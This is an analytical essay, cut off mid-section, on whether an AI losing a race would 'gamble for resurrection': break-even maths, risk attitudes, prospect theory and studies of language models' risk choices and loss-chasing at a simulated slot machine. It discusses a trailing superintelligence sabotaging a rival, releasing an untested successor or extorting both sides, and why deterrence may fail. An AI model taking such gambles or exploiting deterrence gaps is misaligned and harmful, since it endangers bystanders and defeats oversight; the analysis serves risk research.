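# Gambling for resurrection: would an AI that is losing a race take desperate risks, and could it still be deterred?

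## What is gambling for resurrection, and why would an AI do it?

Gambling for resurrection means taking a risk, often one with a poor average result, because it offers the only escape from an expected defeat. Economists use the phrase for insolvent banks that put depositors' money into speculative loans, and political scientists use it for leaders who prolong wars they are losing. The same reasoning could apply to AI systems, or to the companies and governments running them, if they come to compete for a prize that only one of them can win.

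Suppose two rival superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people at almost everything, each want computing power and influence to pursue their own aims. One, the front-runner, is improving faster, and within months it will be able to block anything its rival tries. The other, the trailing agent, foresees this and expects to lose its computers and its say over what happens afterwards, with no later chance to recover. A trailing agent's settlement is what it keeps if it accepts defeat without gambling, which in this case is close to nothing.

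The trailing agent still has some long shots. It could release an untested successor, hoping that it is strong enough to close the gap and still shares its predecessor's aims. It could sabotage the front-runner's development, or attack openly before the gap widens. It could also threaten to ruin both sides unless the front-runner makes room for it. All of these will probably fail, and an agent in a secure position would refuse them. But the trailing agent's failure outcome, meaning what it has left if it gambles and loses, may be hardly worse than the settlement.

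No such contest has taken place, and the closest descriptions of one are mostly about states. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that at most one party can win a race between the United States and China, and that the winner might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. They add that a superintelligence that escaped human control might gain that advantage itself. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney asks what China would do if it expected an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. He lists responses ranging from cyberattacks on data centres to covert sabotage, missile strikes and even nuclear strikes, and he considers the more severe ones much less likely.

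Losing the race might not mean complete defeat. Delaney puts the chance that China comes to expect near-total disempowerment at about 70%, but notes that even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a weaker state's nuclear forces. However, the decision to gamble depends on what the trailing agent believes, so an agent could gamble to avoid a defeat that would never have happened. Rendall and colleagues observe that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead and by how much.

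### Where the phrase comes from

Economists were using the phrase "gambling for resurrection" for American savings and loan institutions several years before *Optimal Imperfection?*, the 1995 book by the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke to which a popular account traces it. These institutions, or "thrifts", took deposits under government insurance and lent them out, and large numbers of them failed during the 1980s. Kane (1989), in *How Incentive-Incompatible Deposit-Insurance Funds Fail*, wrote of "endgame gambles" by failing institutions. The full phrase was in circulation by May 1990, when the political scientists Thomas Romer and Barry Weingast took a paper on the crisis to a conference. The published version, *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* (Romer and Weingast, 1991), puts "gambling for resurrection" in quotation marks, as a description that others had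 already given.

They explain the behaviour by the owners' incentives. Regulators had let many insolvent thrifts stay open, and the owners had little or nothing left to lose by making a high-risk investment. If it paid off, the thrift might become solvent again and the owners would keep the gains. If it failed, the deposit insurer and ultimately the taxpayer would cover the loss. Two years later, *Looting*, by Akerlof and Romer (1993; Paul Romer, not Thomas), listed "gambling on resurrection" among economists' colourful names for this strategy, along with "fourth-quarter football" and "heads I win, tails I break even". The name is still used, but economists disagree about how banks actually behave. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) found that distressed American banks tend to reduce their risks.

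The phrase appeared in the study of war at least a year before the book, in the title of Downs and Rocke's (1994) article *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*. They start from the fact that a head of state knows far more about a foreign conflict than the citizens do, so citizens cannot judge whether a war was a sensible decision at the time and have to go by how it turned out. Removing leaders whose wars go badly discourages reckless leaders from starting wars. But it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to fight on, because stopping now means removal, even where a well-informed public would have ended the war. Downs and Rocke may well have borrowed the phrase from banking, but they added a point that matters for any attempt at deterrence: a penalty for defeat itself, imposed whether or not the loser has gambled, can cause the gamble.

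### Utility, caution and deterrence

*Utility* is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. For example, a chess program might assign a utility of 1 to a win, one half to a draw and 0 to a loss. According to the standard theory of choice, an agent that is unsure what its acts will lead to should multiply the utility of each possible result of an act by its probability, add these up, and pick the act with the highest total.

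An agent is *risk-averse* if it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff, because each extra unit is worth less to it than the last. For example, a person who chooses $500 for certain over a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing is risk-averse.

Even a risk-averse AI might gamble for resurrection if it had little to lose, so training AI systems to be cautious may not remove the problem. In the coin toss, the cautious person declines to gamble because they can have $500 for certain. If they were offered one dollar instead, they would probably toss the coin, even though their attitude to risk had not changed. An agent's *break-even chance* is the probability of success above which it prefers the gamble to the settlement. This depends partly on how cautious the agent is, but even for a cautious agent it falls towards zero as the settlement gets closer to the failure outcome.

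Deterrence means getting another party to refrain from an act by changing what it expects to happen if it acts. *Deterrence by punishment* threatens to make that party worse off afterwards, as when a nuclear power promises to retaliate against anyone who attacks it. *Deterrence by denial* makes the act unlikely to succeed, as when a company buries its data centres so deep that bombing them would achieve little. Delaney discusses both in the case of states. He gives fear of fierce American retaliation as a reason for China to hold back. He also considers hardened underground data centres and training spread over many sites, which might let American development continue through an attack.

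*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible future in which countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. For such threats to deter, there would need to be clear red lines that each side can monitor and has communicated to the other, along with a credible ability to carry out the threat and the will to do it. These conditions mostly concern the party making the threat, but a trailing agent's own situation can also make it hard to deter. Punishment works by making a failed gamble clearly worse for the agent than the settlement. If the agent already expects to lose everything it cares about, the front-runner may have trouble finding anything more to take away. Denial avoids this problem because it lowers the gamble's chance of success and doesn't depend on making failure worse. However, it has to push that chance below the agent's break-even chance,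 which may itself be very low.

The same reasoning applies to the trailing agent's own threats. A threat to ruin both sides is hard to believe if the agent making it has a lot to lose by carrying it out, but easier to believe if that agent expects to be ruined anyway. An agent that is hard to deter may therefore also be in a good position to extort others.

### Who pays for a failed gamble

The trailing agent's gamble usually harms others too. Suppose the untested successor has a one in twenty chance of rescuing the agent, and otherwise runs out of control and does enormous damage. A settlement is worth almost nothing to the agent, so it is better off taking that chance. But everyone else then faces a nineteen in twenty chance of a catastrophe that would not have happened if the agent had accepted defeat. The agent can make this choice without being irrational or wishing anyone harm.

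The thrifts had a milder version of this. When Romer and Weingast wrote, official estimates of the cost to taxpayers exceeded $300 billion, and they thought gambling for resurrection might well be largely responsible for the problem's explosive growth. An AI race could have far more bystanders, and they have no insurance fund to draw on.

### Four routes to the same behaviour

From the outside, one desperate gamble looks much like another, but there are at least four separate reasons why an agent might make one.

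- Defeat may be as bad for the agent as a failed gamble, so that it gives up nothing by trying.
- The losses may fall on others, as they do under limited liability, an arrangement in which losses beyond some point are somebody else's problem and the agent ignores them.
- The agent may need to reach some threshold, with everything short of it counting as a total loss, so that a modest but certain result is worth no more to it than a disaster.
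- The agent may have a taste for risk when facing losses, which psychologists have studied in people: it compares outcomes with a reference point, such as what it had before, and takes chances to get back there that it would refuse if it were ahead.

A survival threshold can make a gamble worthwhile even when it doesn't improve the average outcome. Say an AI needs 50 units of computing power to keep running, and expects to end up with 40. A coin toss between 80 units and zero also averages 40, but it gives the AI an even chance of survival, while a certain 40 gives it no chance. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) models war in a similar way, with leaders who care only about staying in office and need majority support to do so. These leaders take risks when the war is going badly and avoid them when it is going well, even though the model gives them no psychological liking for risk.

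Real cases can combine these reasons. A leader of the kind Downs and Rocke describe loses office whether he stops the war or fights on and loses, while soldiers and citizens suffer much of the harm from the extra fighting. Identifying which reasons apply still matters because the remedies differ. A regulator can address limited liability by making owners put more of their own money at stake, but that wouldn't help with an agent that already bears all its losses and has nothing left. Offering a slightly larger share in defeat might persuade an agent that values every unit, but not one that would still be short of its threshold. If an AI has picked up a human-like taste for risk from its training, developers might be able to train it out, whereas the other three reasons would apply even to a purely calculating agent.

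### The claim that a trailing superintelligence cannot be deterred

Together, these ideas suggest that no threat can stop a superintelligence from gambling once it expects to lose a race for good. Defeat and a failed gamble would each leave it with almost nothing it values, so punishment could not make a failed gamble much worse than defeat. The superintelligence would therefore take a long shot as long as it had a real chance of success.

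An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes nearly this argument about states. It describes losing the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks) as "fatal for the loser". It argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other can destroy it, therefore gives way to an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the rival does. Washington and Beijing could both know the technology is dangerous and still race because each fears the other's victory more.

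Other work on states finds restraint more plausible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a model in which a front-runner and a laggard each choose between safety and racing. In one region of the model, labelled "Preemption", both sides race because they fear the rival's lead more than they fear catastrophe, which is as grim as the Lowy Institute's account. But each player also has a threshold beyond which it prefers to pause even if its rival keeps racing. A laggard past that threshold would rather lose than risk ruin, so its choice depends on how much worse it considers ruin than defeat. Even if China does expect to be disempowered, Delaney puts the chance that it would attack American AI development hard enough to delay it by six months at only about 60%, partly because it would fear retaliation.

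It is unclear how far this applies to an AI. A defeated state still has cities and people that its rulers usually care about, so an opponent can threaten to retaliate against them. A superintelligence might have nothing comparable. Or it might have aims that a front-runner could partly satisfy while giving up little, or could set back much further than defeat alone would. Then the gap between what the AI would get by settling and what it would get if its gamble failed would be larger than the claim assumes.

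## How good must the odds be before a cautious agent gambles?

A trailing agent that can no longer win by ordinary means can either accept defeat and keep the settlement, or gamble and end up with a win or the failure outcome. Let u(win), u(settlement) and u(failure) be the agent's utility from each outcome, and let p be the chance that the gamble succeeds. The agent prefers winning to the other two outcomes and considers failure no better than the settlement.

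The total for gambling, called its expected utility, is p × u(win) + (1 − p) × u(failure). Accepting defeat gives u(settlement) for certain. At the break-even chance, p*, the two are equal:

p* × u(win) + (1 − p*) × u(failure) = u(settlement)

Solving for p* gives

p* = (u(settlement) − u(failure)) / (u(win) − u(failure))

The top of the fraction is what the agent gives up if it gambles and fails instead of settling. The bottom is the difference in value between winning and failure. If the settlement lies three quarters of the way up from failure to winning, the agent needs a better than three in four chance of winning before it will gamble. Threats are meant to lower u(failure), defences lower p, and payments raise u(settlement).

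The formula is nearly a definition of utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery that sends her to Cardiff with a chance of 3/4 and otherwise to Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, Bangkok is 3/4. If they count as 1 and 5, Bangkok is 4, and the formula still gives a break-even chance of 3/4. *Explaining the BDM*, a guide to measuring how much people value things, calls this break-even chance the "probability equivalent".

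Utilities in this sense come from an agent's choices between gambles, so nobody can work out the break-even chance from the agent's resources alone. A front-runner might know exactly how many computers its rival would keep after a defeat, but it would also need to know how much the rival values them.

### How much difference caution makes

If winning gives the agent the whole prize and failure gives it nothing, so that u(win) is 1 and u(failure) is 0, the break-even chance equals the utility of the settlement.

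An agent with *linear* utility values a share of the prize in proportion to its size, so it is indifferent to risk and its break-even chance equals its share in the settlement. An agent with *square-root* utility is risk-averse. It values a quarter of the prize half as much as the whole, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. A much more cautious agent might have *tenth-root* utility and value a quarter of the prize 87% as much as the whole.

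| Settlement (share of the prize) | Break-even chance, linear utility | Break-even chance, square-root utility | Break-even chance, tenth-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 87% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 40% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a quarter of the prize guaranteed, the square-root agent turns down any gamble with less than a 50% chance of success. With 0.01% guaranteed, it accepts any gamble with more than a 1% chance. Its attitude to risk is the same in both cases, but in the second it has much less to lose, so its caution restrains it less.

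However, "something" can be very little if the agent is cautious enough. The tenth-root agent still wants a 40% chance of winning before it will risk a settlement worth one ten-thousandth of the prize. The settlement would have to shrink to one part in 10^20 to bring the agent's break-even chance down to 1%. So knowing that a settlement is small isn't enough to predict whether an agent will gamble, because some agents might greatly prefer having a little to having nothing.

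In the extreme case, such as logarithmic utility, utility falls without limit as the agent's share approaches zero. An agent like this that had anything at all would refuse every gamble that might leave it with nothing, so it would have no break-even chance short of certainty. The standard theory normally excludes such cases by assuming *continuity*, which means that any outcome between the best and the worst is exactly as good as some gamble between those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that this assumption fails if an outcome can be infinitely bad. But even this agent loses its reason to hold back if the settlement would also leave it with nothing, because refusing to gamble would no longer avoid the infinitely bad outcome.

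The table also shows that a risk-averse agent of this kind never takes a gamble that averages less than its settlement, since its break-even chance is at least as high as its guaranteed share in every row. When such an agent gambles for resurrection, the average result is better for the agent than settling, though it may be terrible for everyone else or poor compared with what the agent had before it fell behind.

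### When only winning and losing are left

If the settlement is exactly as bad as failure, the top of the fraction is zero, so the break-even chance is also zero. An agent that prefers winning will then gamble on any chance of winning above zero, however risk-averse it is.

Risk attitude doesn't affect the choice here because it concerns how an agent values middling outcomes compared with extreme ones, and there are no middling outcomes. According to *On the Performance of the Lottery Procedure for Controlling Risk Preferences*, when a lottery has only two prizes, its expected utility rises linearly with the chance of the better one, whatever the shape of the utility function. A cautious agent and a reckless one would therefore both choose a 5% chance of winning over a 3% chance.

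Caution matters again once a third outcome is possible. Suppose the agent can choose between a 5% chance of the whole prize and a 12% chance of a quarter of it, and gets nothing if the gamble fails. An agent with linear utility prefers the first gamble, since 5% is more than a quarter of 12%. The square-root agent values a quarter of the prize half as much as the whole, so the second gamble is worth 6% of the whole prize's utility to it, compared with 5% for the first, and it prefers the second. Its caution can affect which long shot it takes, even though it has nothing to lose by taking one.

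Economists have tried to use the two-prize result in experiments. They pay people in tickets for a draw with two prizes, where each ticket adds the same amount to the chance of the better prize. People who maximise expected utility should then maximise their average number of tickets and ignore risk. *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries* reports that people who were generally risk-averse about money moved significantly towards indifference to risk when they played for tickets. But *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality* (Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos, 2021) reports that the method failed in two standard tests of risk attitude. The two-prize result holds for agents that maximise expected utility, but people only partly behave like that, and an AI might not either.

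There are also rival theories of how an agent *should* choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "rank-dependent" theories, in which an outcome's weight depends on both its probability and how it ranks among the act's possible outcomes. For example, a pessimistic agent might square its chance of winning, so that a 10% chance counts as only 1%. If settling has 1% of the utility of winning, this agent needs a 10% chance of winning before it will gamble. But if settling is no better than failing, its break-even chance is still zero, because any real chance of winning has some weight.

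Ignoring tiny probabilities would make more difference. Some philosophers argue that an agent should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Such an agent would see no benefit in a gamble whose chance of success fell below its cut-off, so any slight disadvantage to gambling would lead it to accept defeat. This might rule out the wildest schemes, but probably not a gamble with a one in twenty chance that an untested successor would rescue the agent.

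### The chance of winning without the gamble

An agent that is behind has not always lost. Call its remaining chance of winning by ordinary means q. If it carries on as before, it wins with chance q and otherwise gets the settlement. For this agent the settlement is worth as much as a p* chance of winning, so carrying on is worth as much as a chance of

q + (1 − q) × p*

The gamble's chance of success has to exceed this figure, assuming that the agent gives up its ordinary chance of catching up by gambling. The square-root agent with a settlement worth 1% of the prize had a break-even chance of 10%. If it also has a 20% chance of catching up without gambling, it will gamble only if the gamble's chance of success is above 28%. If the settlement is worthless, the threshold is 20%, the same as its chance of catching up.

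So an agent that would get nothing of value from a settlement accepts any odds, however low, only when it has no other way to win. While it still has a 20% chance of winning normally, it should refuse a sabotage plan with a 15% chance of success, even though defeat would leave it with nothing. If it wrongly believes that it can't catch up, it may go ahead with the plan and reduce its chance of winning.

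An agent may also be able to wait and gamble later. Suppose its sabotage plan has a 15% chance of working today but only a 5% chance next month, because the front-runner is improving its defences. By next month the agent will also know whether it has caught up without sabotage. If it has a 20% chance of catching up, waiting gives it a 24% chance of success (20% plus 5% of the remaining 80%), so it should wait. If it has only an 8% chance of catching up, waiting gives it a 12.6% chance, so it should gamble now. The agent may therefore gamble while it still has some chance of catching up without sabotage, if the plan's odds are falling quickly enough.

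### Bold play

The risk-averse agents in the table never accept a gamble whose average outcome is worse than their settlement. An agent that needs to reach a target may accept one, and the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how it should bet.

Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, explains their result with a casino game called red and black. A player bets repeatedly at even money, winning or losing the amount she stakes each time, and stops when she reaches her target or runs out of money. Suppose she has $100 and owes $1,000 to people who will kill her if she doesn't repay it in full. She bets on red at an American roulette wheel, where her chance of winning each bet is 18 in 38, or about 47%.

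She could play *timidly*, betting $1 at a time. Her chance of reaching $1,000 is then about 7 in 10^42. Or she could play *boldly*, staking everything she has each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. She bets $100, then $200, then $400. If she wins all three, she has $800 and bets only the $200 she still needs. If she loses that bet, she has $600 left and stakes $400. Her chance of reaching $1,000 this way is about 8%. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy does better when the odds are against the player.

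Bold play works because it exposes her money to the casino's advantage fewer times. On average, she loses about five cents of every dollar she stakes. The timid player makes about 1,900 bets on average and stakes $1,900 in total, so she almost certainly loses her $100. The bold player usually finishes within a few bets and stakes about $340 in total on average. If the game were fair, both strategies would give her exactly a 10% chance of success.

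If the odds favoured her, she should make small bets instead, because a small advantage adds up over many bets, whichever side has it. With a 20 in 38 chance of winning each bet, $1 bets would reach the target more than 99.9% of the time, while bold play would reach it about 12% of the time.

The bold player gambles even though she could walk away with $100 and ends up with about $82 on average if she plays. In the break-even formula, $100 and nothing have the same utility for her because both leave her dead, so her break-even chance is zero. Goemans and Fey's war leaders face the same kind of threshold.

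Something similar may hold in a race between AI systems. If the front-runner has an advantage in every encounter, it will probably win a long series of small ones. A trailing agent that needs outright victory would do better to stake a lot on a few attempts.

The comparison has two limits. First, bold play assumes that the odds stay the same, but an agent's chances in a race would probably depend on how much it has left. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* notes that Dubins showed bold play need not be best if the chance of winning varies with the player's fortune. Second, bold play is not the only optimal strategy even in the simple game. Siegrist describes another in which the player first tries to reach half the target. When she has $400 she stakes only $100, and once she has $500 she stakes all of it. Her chance of success is still about 8%, so a desperate agent could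 make some fairly modest moves before it risks everything.

### Hungry birds

Biologists have applied the same idea to animals that need a certain amount of food to survive. A small bird in winter has to store enough energy by dusk to last the night. Suppose it can feed in two places that offer the same amount of food on average, one steady and the other variable. According to the *energy-budget rule*, it should choose the steady place if the average intake would keep it alive, and the variable place if it wouldn't.

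Suppose the bird needs 100 units of energy by dusk and expects to collect 90. Its total follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 5 units in the steady place and 20 in the variable one. Its chance of surviving is about 2% in the steady place and 31% in the variable one. If it expects to collect 110 units instead, its chances are about 98% in the steady place and 69% in the variable one.

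Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, tested the rule on four juncos, which are small North American songbirds. Each bird chose repeatedly between a dish with a fixed number of seeds and a dish that held one of two amounts with equal probability and the same average. In some tests the birds went without food for an hour and then got 120 seeds an hour, more than enough to meet their needs for the day. In others they went without food for four hours and then got 60 seeds an hour, less than half of what they still needed.

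The results fitted the rule well. The birds clearly preferred the fixed dish in 26 of 34 tests when food was plentiful, and the variable dish in 19 of 20 when it was scarce. When the supply roughly matched their needs, they showed no clear preference in 16 of 30 tests.

But the tests with too little food involved only three birds, and the variable dish could not have met their needs. Its larger amount was never more than twice the average. With perfect luck, a bird could have eaten 540 seeds in the remaining four and a half hours, but it needed 602 to keep its weight steady. So the juncos can't have been choosing the dish that would get them through that day without losing weight. They may have been following a rule of thumb that works in the wild, where a lucky find can be much bigger.

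Later experiments have mostly failed to find the same pattern. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) cites an earlier count in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. Some studies found the opposite. For example, *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice* reports that mice became more risk-averse when they were short of food or water. Animals also often abandon a variable option after a bad result. Under the rule they never should, because a bad result leaves them even further below their target.

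Some of these failures may be the experimenters' fault. Houston and Rosenström point out that an animal's behaviour evolved for its natural surroundings, so a prediction based on laboratory conditions may leave out something that matters in the wild. They also reject the idea that the rule explains prospect theory, the psychological account of why people take risks to avoid losses, because the bird is maximising its chance of survival. The mathematics of the rule is sound, but an agent in a desperate position will not necessarily act on it.

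### People close to a threshold

People seem to respond to a threshold set by an experimenter. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) summarises laboratory games in which players need a minimum number of points to be sure of any payment. Players tend to take fewer risks when they are above the minimum and more when below it.

They analysed repeated surveys of 472 adults in Britain and France to look for a similar threshold in ordinary life. Participants chose between a 50% chance of €800 and certain sums ranging from €100 to €700. The researchers expected people who could only just meet their basic needs to be especially cautious, because they had the most to lose, and expected people who couldn't meet those needs to take more risks.

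Among the 5% of answers from people who felt least secure about their money, home and job, 12% showed extreme risk-taking, compared with 6% of all answers. Extreme risk-takers turned down at least one certain sum larger than the gamble's average payoff of €400. But complete refusal to gamble was also more common in the least secure group, at 24% compared with 17% overall.

This is fairly weak evidence for a threshold. The gambles were hypothetical, and the predicted pattern was clear only when de Courson and colleagues measured security by people's own sense of it, and then in only one of two statistical models. With a measure based on income and unavoidable costs, the poorest group was significantly more likely to refuse every gamble, but not significantly more likely to take extreme risks. If the pattern is real, a rival could become more careful when weakened a little, then reckless if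 weakened further.

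## Would an AI seek risk when facing losses, as people do?

People sometimes gamble even when they are far from a survival threshold, because the safe option feels like a loss. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained this in 1979 with *prospect theory*, an account of how people actually choose between risky options. Language models learn from human writing, so they may have learned the same tendency. If so, an AI that is losing a race could take gambles that a purely calculating agent would turn down.

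### Gains, losses and the reference point

In prospect theory, a person's reference point is often what they have now, but it can also be what they expected. Someone who was counting on a $1,000 bonus and gets $600 may feel they have lost $400, though they are $600 richer.

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The choice was hypothetical, but 3,000 pounds was about a month's net income for a typical Israeli family. The gamble pays 3,200 on average, yet 80% chose the certain 3,000. When the same options were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average.

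The theory explains this reversal partly by the shape of the *value curve*, which gets flatter the further an outcome is from the reference point. For gains, this produces ordinary risk aversion. But a second $100 of losses also hurts less than the first, so someone who would otherwise lose $100 for certain may risk losing $200 for a chance of losing nothing.

The curve is also steeper for losses than for gains, which Kahneman and Tversky called *loss aversion*. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), they asked people how large a prize would make them accept an even chance of losing $100. The median answer was $202.

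Finally, people don't weight outcomes by their true probabilities. They give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little. Together with the value curve, this produces a *fourfold pattern*, which Tversky and Kahneman found in the choices of 25 graduate students:

| | Probability of 50% or more | Probability of 10% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | Cautious in 88% of choices | Risk-seeking in 78% |
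| Losses | Risk-seeking in 87% of choices | Cautious in 80% |

People usually pay to avoid a small chance of a large loss, as they do when they buy insurance. But they gamble when the loss is likely, as it is for a trailing agent that expects defeat.

### A sure loss against a long shot

Tversky and Kahneman also fitted formulas to the students' choices. With their median estimates, the value of losing an amount x is

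−2.25 × x^0.88

and the weight of a loss that has probability p is

p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

Suppose someone must choose between a sure loss of 100 and a gamble with a 95% chance of losing 110 and a 5% chance of losing nothing. The sure loss scores −2.25 × 100^0.88, or about −130. Losing 110 scores about −141, but the second formula gives a 95% chance a weight of only 0.85. The gamble therefore scores about −120, so a person with these estimates would take it, even though it loses 104.5 on average.

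Probability weighting makes the gamble score better than the sure loss, because it treats a 5% chance of escape as if it were about 15%. The value curve alone isn't enough to explain the choice. With the true 95% chance of loss, the gamble would score about −134, which is worse than the sure loss. Loss aversion has no effect here because it multiplies both scores by 2.25.

The same person would refuse the gamble if the possible loss were more than about 120, so this bias alone would not lead them to risk something far worse than defeat at such long odds.

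The choice of reference point can make a bigger difference. Suppose an agent has $200. It can settle and keep $100, or gamble and end up with either the full $200 or nothing. If it compares these outcomes with the $200 it has now, settling is a sure loss of $100. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that this is as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200, so the agent would gamble if its chance of success were above 36%. If it compares the outcomes with having nothing, settling is a sure gain of $100, and by the same estimates it would gamble only if its chance of success were above 71%. An agent that is indifferent to risk would gamble above 50% in either case.

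### How well does the theory hold up?

The main findings held up in a large retest. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* reports the answers of 4,098 people in 19 countries to 17 of the 1979 questions, with the amounts adjusted to local currencies. The original study based its conclusions on 13 comparisons between questions. In the pooled data, 12 of them came out the same way, but 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979.

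The reversal between gains and losses was the least reliable finding, replicating in 73% of the relevant comparisons across all countries. The 3,000 and 4,000 question produced it in every country. The failures came from questions in which neither option was certain, such as a 25% chance of 3,000 against a 20% chance of 4,000. On those questions, people had no clear preference between the two options, whether the amounts were gains or losses. A trailing agent that can choose certain defeat faces a choice closer to the questions that replicated well.

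It is harder to say how people behave when they could really lose something important. Researchers can't ethically impose large losses on participants, so most evidence about such losses comes from hypothetical questions. Tversky and Kahneman paid their students $25 whatever they chose. They cite evidence that real payments make little difference, but acknowledge that these payments are generally small compared with people's incomes.

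The reference point is also hard to identify. Tversky and Kahneman noted that there was no formal theory of how people frame a choice. A government losing a war might compare its position with the borders before the war, the territory it holds today, or what it promised the public. It might also get used to its losses, so that a settlement that once looked like a disaster comes to seem normal. An analyst who picks the reference point afterwards can make almost any risky decision fit the theory.

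In *Prospect Theory in International Relations* (1992), the political scientist Rose McDermott applied the theory to the Iran hostage crisis. In April 1980, President Jimmy Carter sent a military mission to rescue the American hostages. The mission failed and eight servicemen died. McDermott argued that Carter saw the situation as a loss compared with how things stood before the hostages were taken, and so chose a riskier option than continued diplomatic pressure.

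That is plausible, but Carter also faced an election that November. Goemans and Fey's model of leaders trying to stay in office could explain the same decision without prospect theory. A state's decisions also involve advisers, who may see the choice differently. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, opposed the mission and resigned over it.

### Language models choosing between lotteries

Researchers can test whether a language model seeks risk when facing losses by giving it the same choice twice, described once as a gain and once as a loss. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports such a test on a model called Jev. In the original version of the problem, presenting the outcomes as losses raised the probability that Jev assigned to the risky option by 34 percentage points. In an edited version, presenting them as losses lowered that probability by 11 points. If Jev had a general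 tendency to seek risk when facing losses, it should have appeared in both versions, so Jev may have been repeating a familiar answer to the original problem.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tried to avoid this by writing new problems that resembled the classic ones. They gave them to 20 language models and 360 people. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are leading *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. These three mostly chose the option with the better average outcome, and their answers hardly depended on whether the problem involved gains or losses. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more sensitive to this framing.

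That sensitivity was not clearly a human bias. The order of the options also affected these four models strongly, and gain and loss framing affected them more than it affected people. No leading model's answers correlated with people's above 0.42. GPT-4.1's choices about losses were close to random, according to the formula Ge and colleagues fitted. The experiment also used only three basic pairs of options, so it covers a small range of situations.

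Other researchers have estimated the parameters of prospect theory for language models. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports that the theory fitted larger models better than smaller ones, but some models were more sensitive to losses and others to gains. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimates loss aversion in nine models at 0.88 to 1.59, where 1 means losses and gains count equally. The usual estimate for people is about 2.

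But weak loss aversion doesn't rule out gambling for resurrection. In the choice between losing 100 and probably losing 110, the loss-aversion figure made no difference. When every option is a loss or no change, the curvature of the value curve and the weighting of probabilities matter more. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* reports only small differences in curvature between gains and losses. Prospect theory also fitted eight of the nine models better than the alternatives did, although the models' choices largely followed the average payoff.

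The newest models have moved further towards maximising their average payoff. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a guaranteed number of tokens, and looked for the guaranteed number at which each model switched between the two. An agent that ignores risk should switch at 10, the gamble's average payoff. Among OpenAI's full-size models, GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, the closest to 10 that the method could measure.

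Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It switched at 9.1 tokens when choosing for itself and at about 8 when choosing for a person, and it was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one scenario, the model could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with an even chance of making 80 or 10 that way. In a response that Mikaelson and colleagues quote, Opus 5 chose the certain 14 and explained that it did not value independence for its own sake. A model that truly does not value independence for its own sake has less reason to gamble to regain lost autonomy, whatever its attitude to risk.

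These results give little direct evidence about how a desperate AI would act, because the main tests used even odds and mostly gains. Mikaelson and colleagues call for tests with very low probabilities of extreme outcomes. They also found that several leading models became more cautious as the stakes rose. GPT-5.6 Sol ignored risk when the gamble was worth $10 on average, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average payoff for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 would give up 24%. This doesn't show that the same models would become more cautious as potential losses grew.

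Nor does indifference to risk make an AI safe, because an indifferent agent's break-even chance still shrinks along with its settlement.

### Chasing losses at a slot machine

A trailing AI would have seen its position get worse over time, which a single lottery doesn't capture. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six small or older models play a simulated slot machine over many rounds. Each model started with $100. The machine paid three times the stake 30% of the time, so a model lost ten cents of every dollar it bet on average, and the best strategy was not to play.

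When every bet was $10, the models went bankrupt in at most about 3% of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games, depending on the model. The models increased the share of their money that they bet by an average of 58% after a loss, compared with 28% after a win.

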